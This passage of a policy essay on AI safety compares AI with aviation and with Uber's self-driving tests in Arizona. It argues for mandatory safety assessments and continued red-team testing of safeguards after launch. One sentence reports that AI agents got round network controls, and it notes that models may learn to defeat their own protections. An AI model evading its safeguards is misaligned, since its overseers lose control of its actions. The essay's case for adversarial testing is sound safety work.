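This reply has two limits. First, the older industries learned from accidents that killed dozens or hundreds of people, and society could recover from each of them. Nobody should plan to learn about engineered diseases that way. Second, unlike a car, an AI system can look for ways round its own safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did when they got round the network controls. A protection that worked last month may fail because the model has become better at defeating it. Checks that a safeguard still works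 therefore need to include deliberate attempts to break it, by people or by other models, and to continue after launch.

A company cannot easily make up for weak regulation. An airline without a working safety management system risks its certificate. When Uber was testing self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona required almost nothing of companies that kept a person in the car, and the federal government only invited them to submit a safety assessment. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that the government require these assessments and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. A similar rule for AI developers would give their safety staff an argument they now lack, because a failed review would delay the launch whatever the product team wanted.
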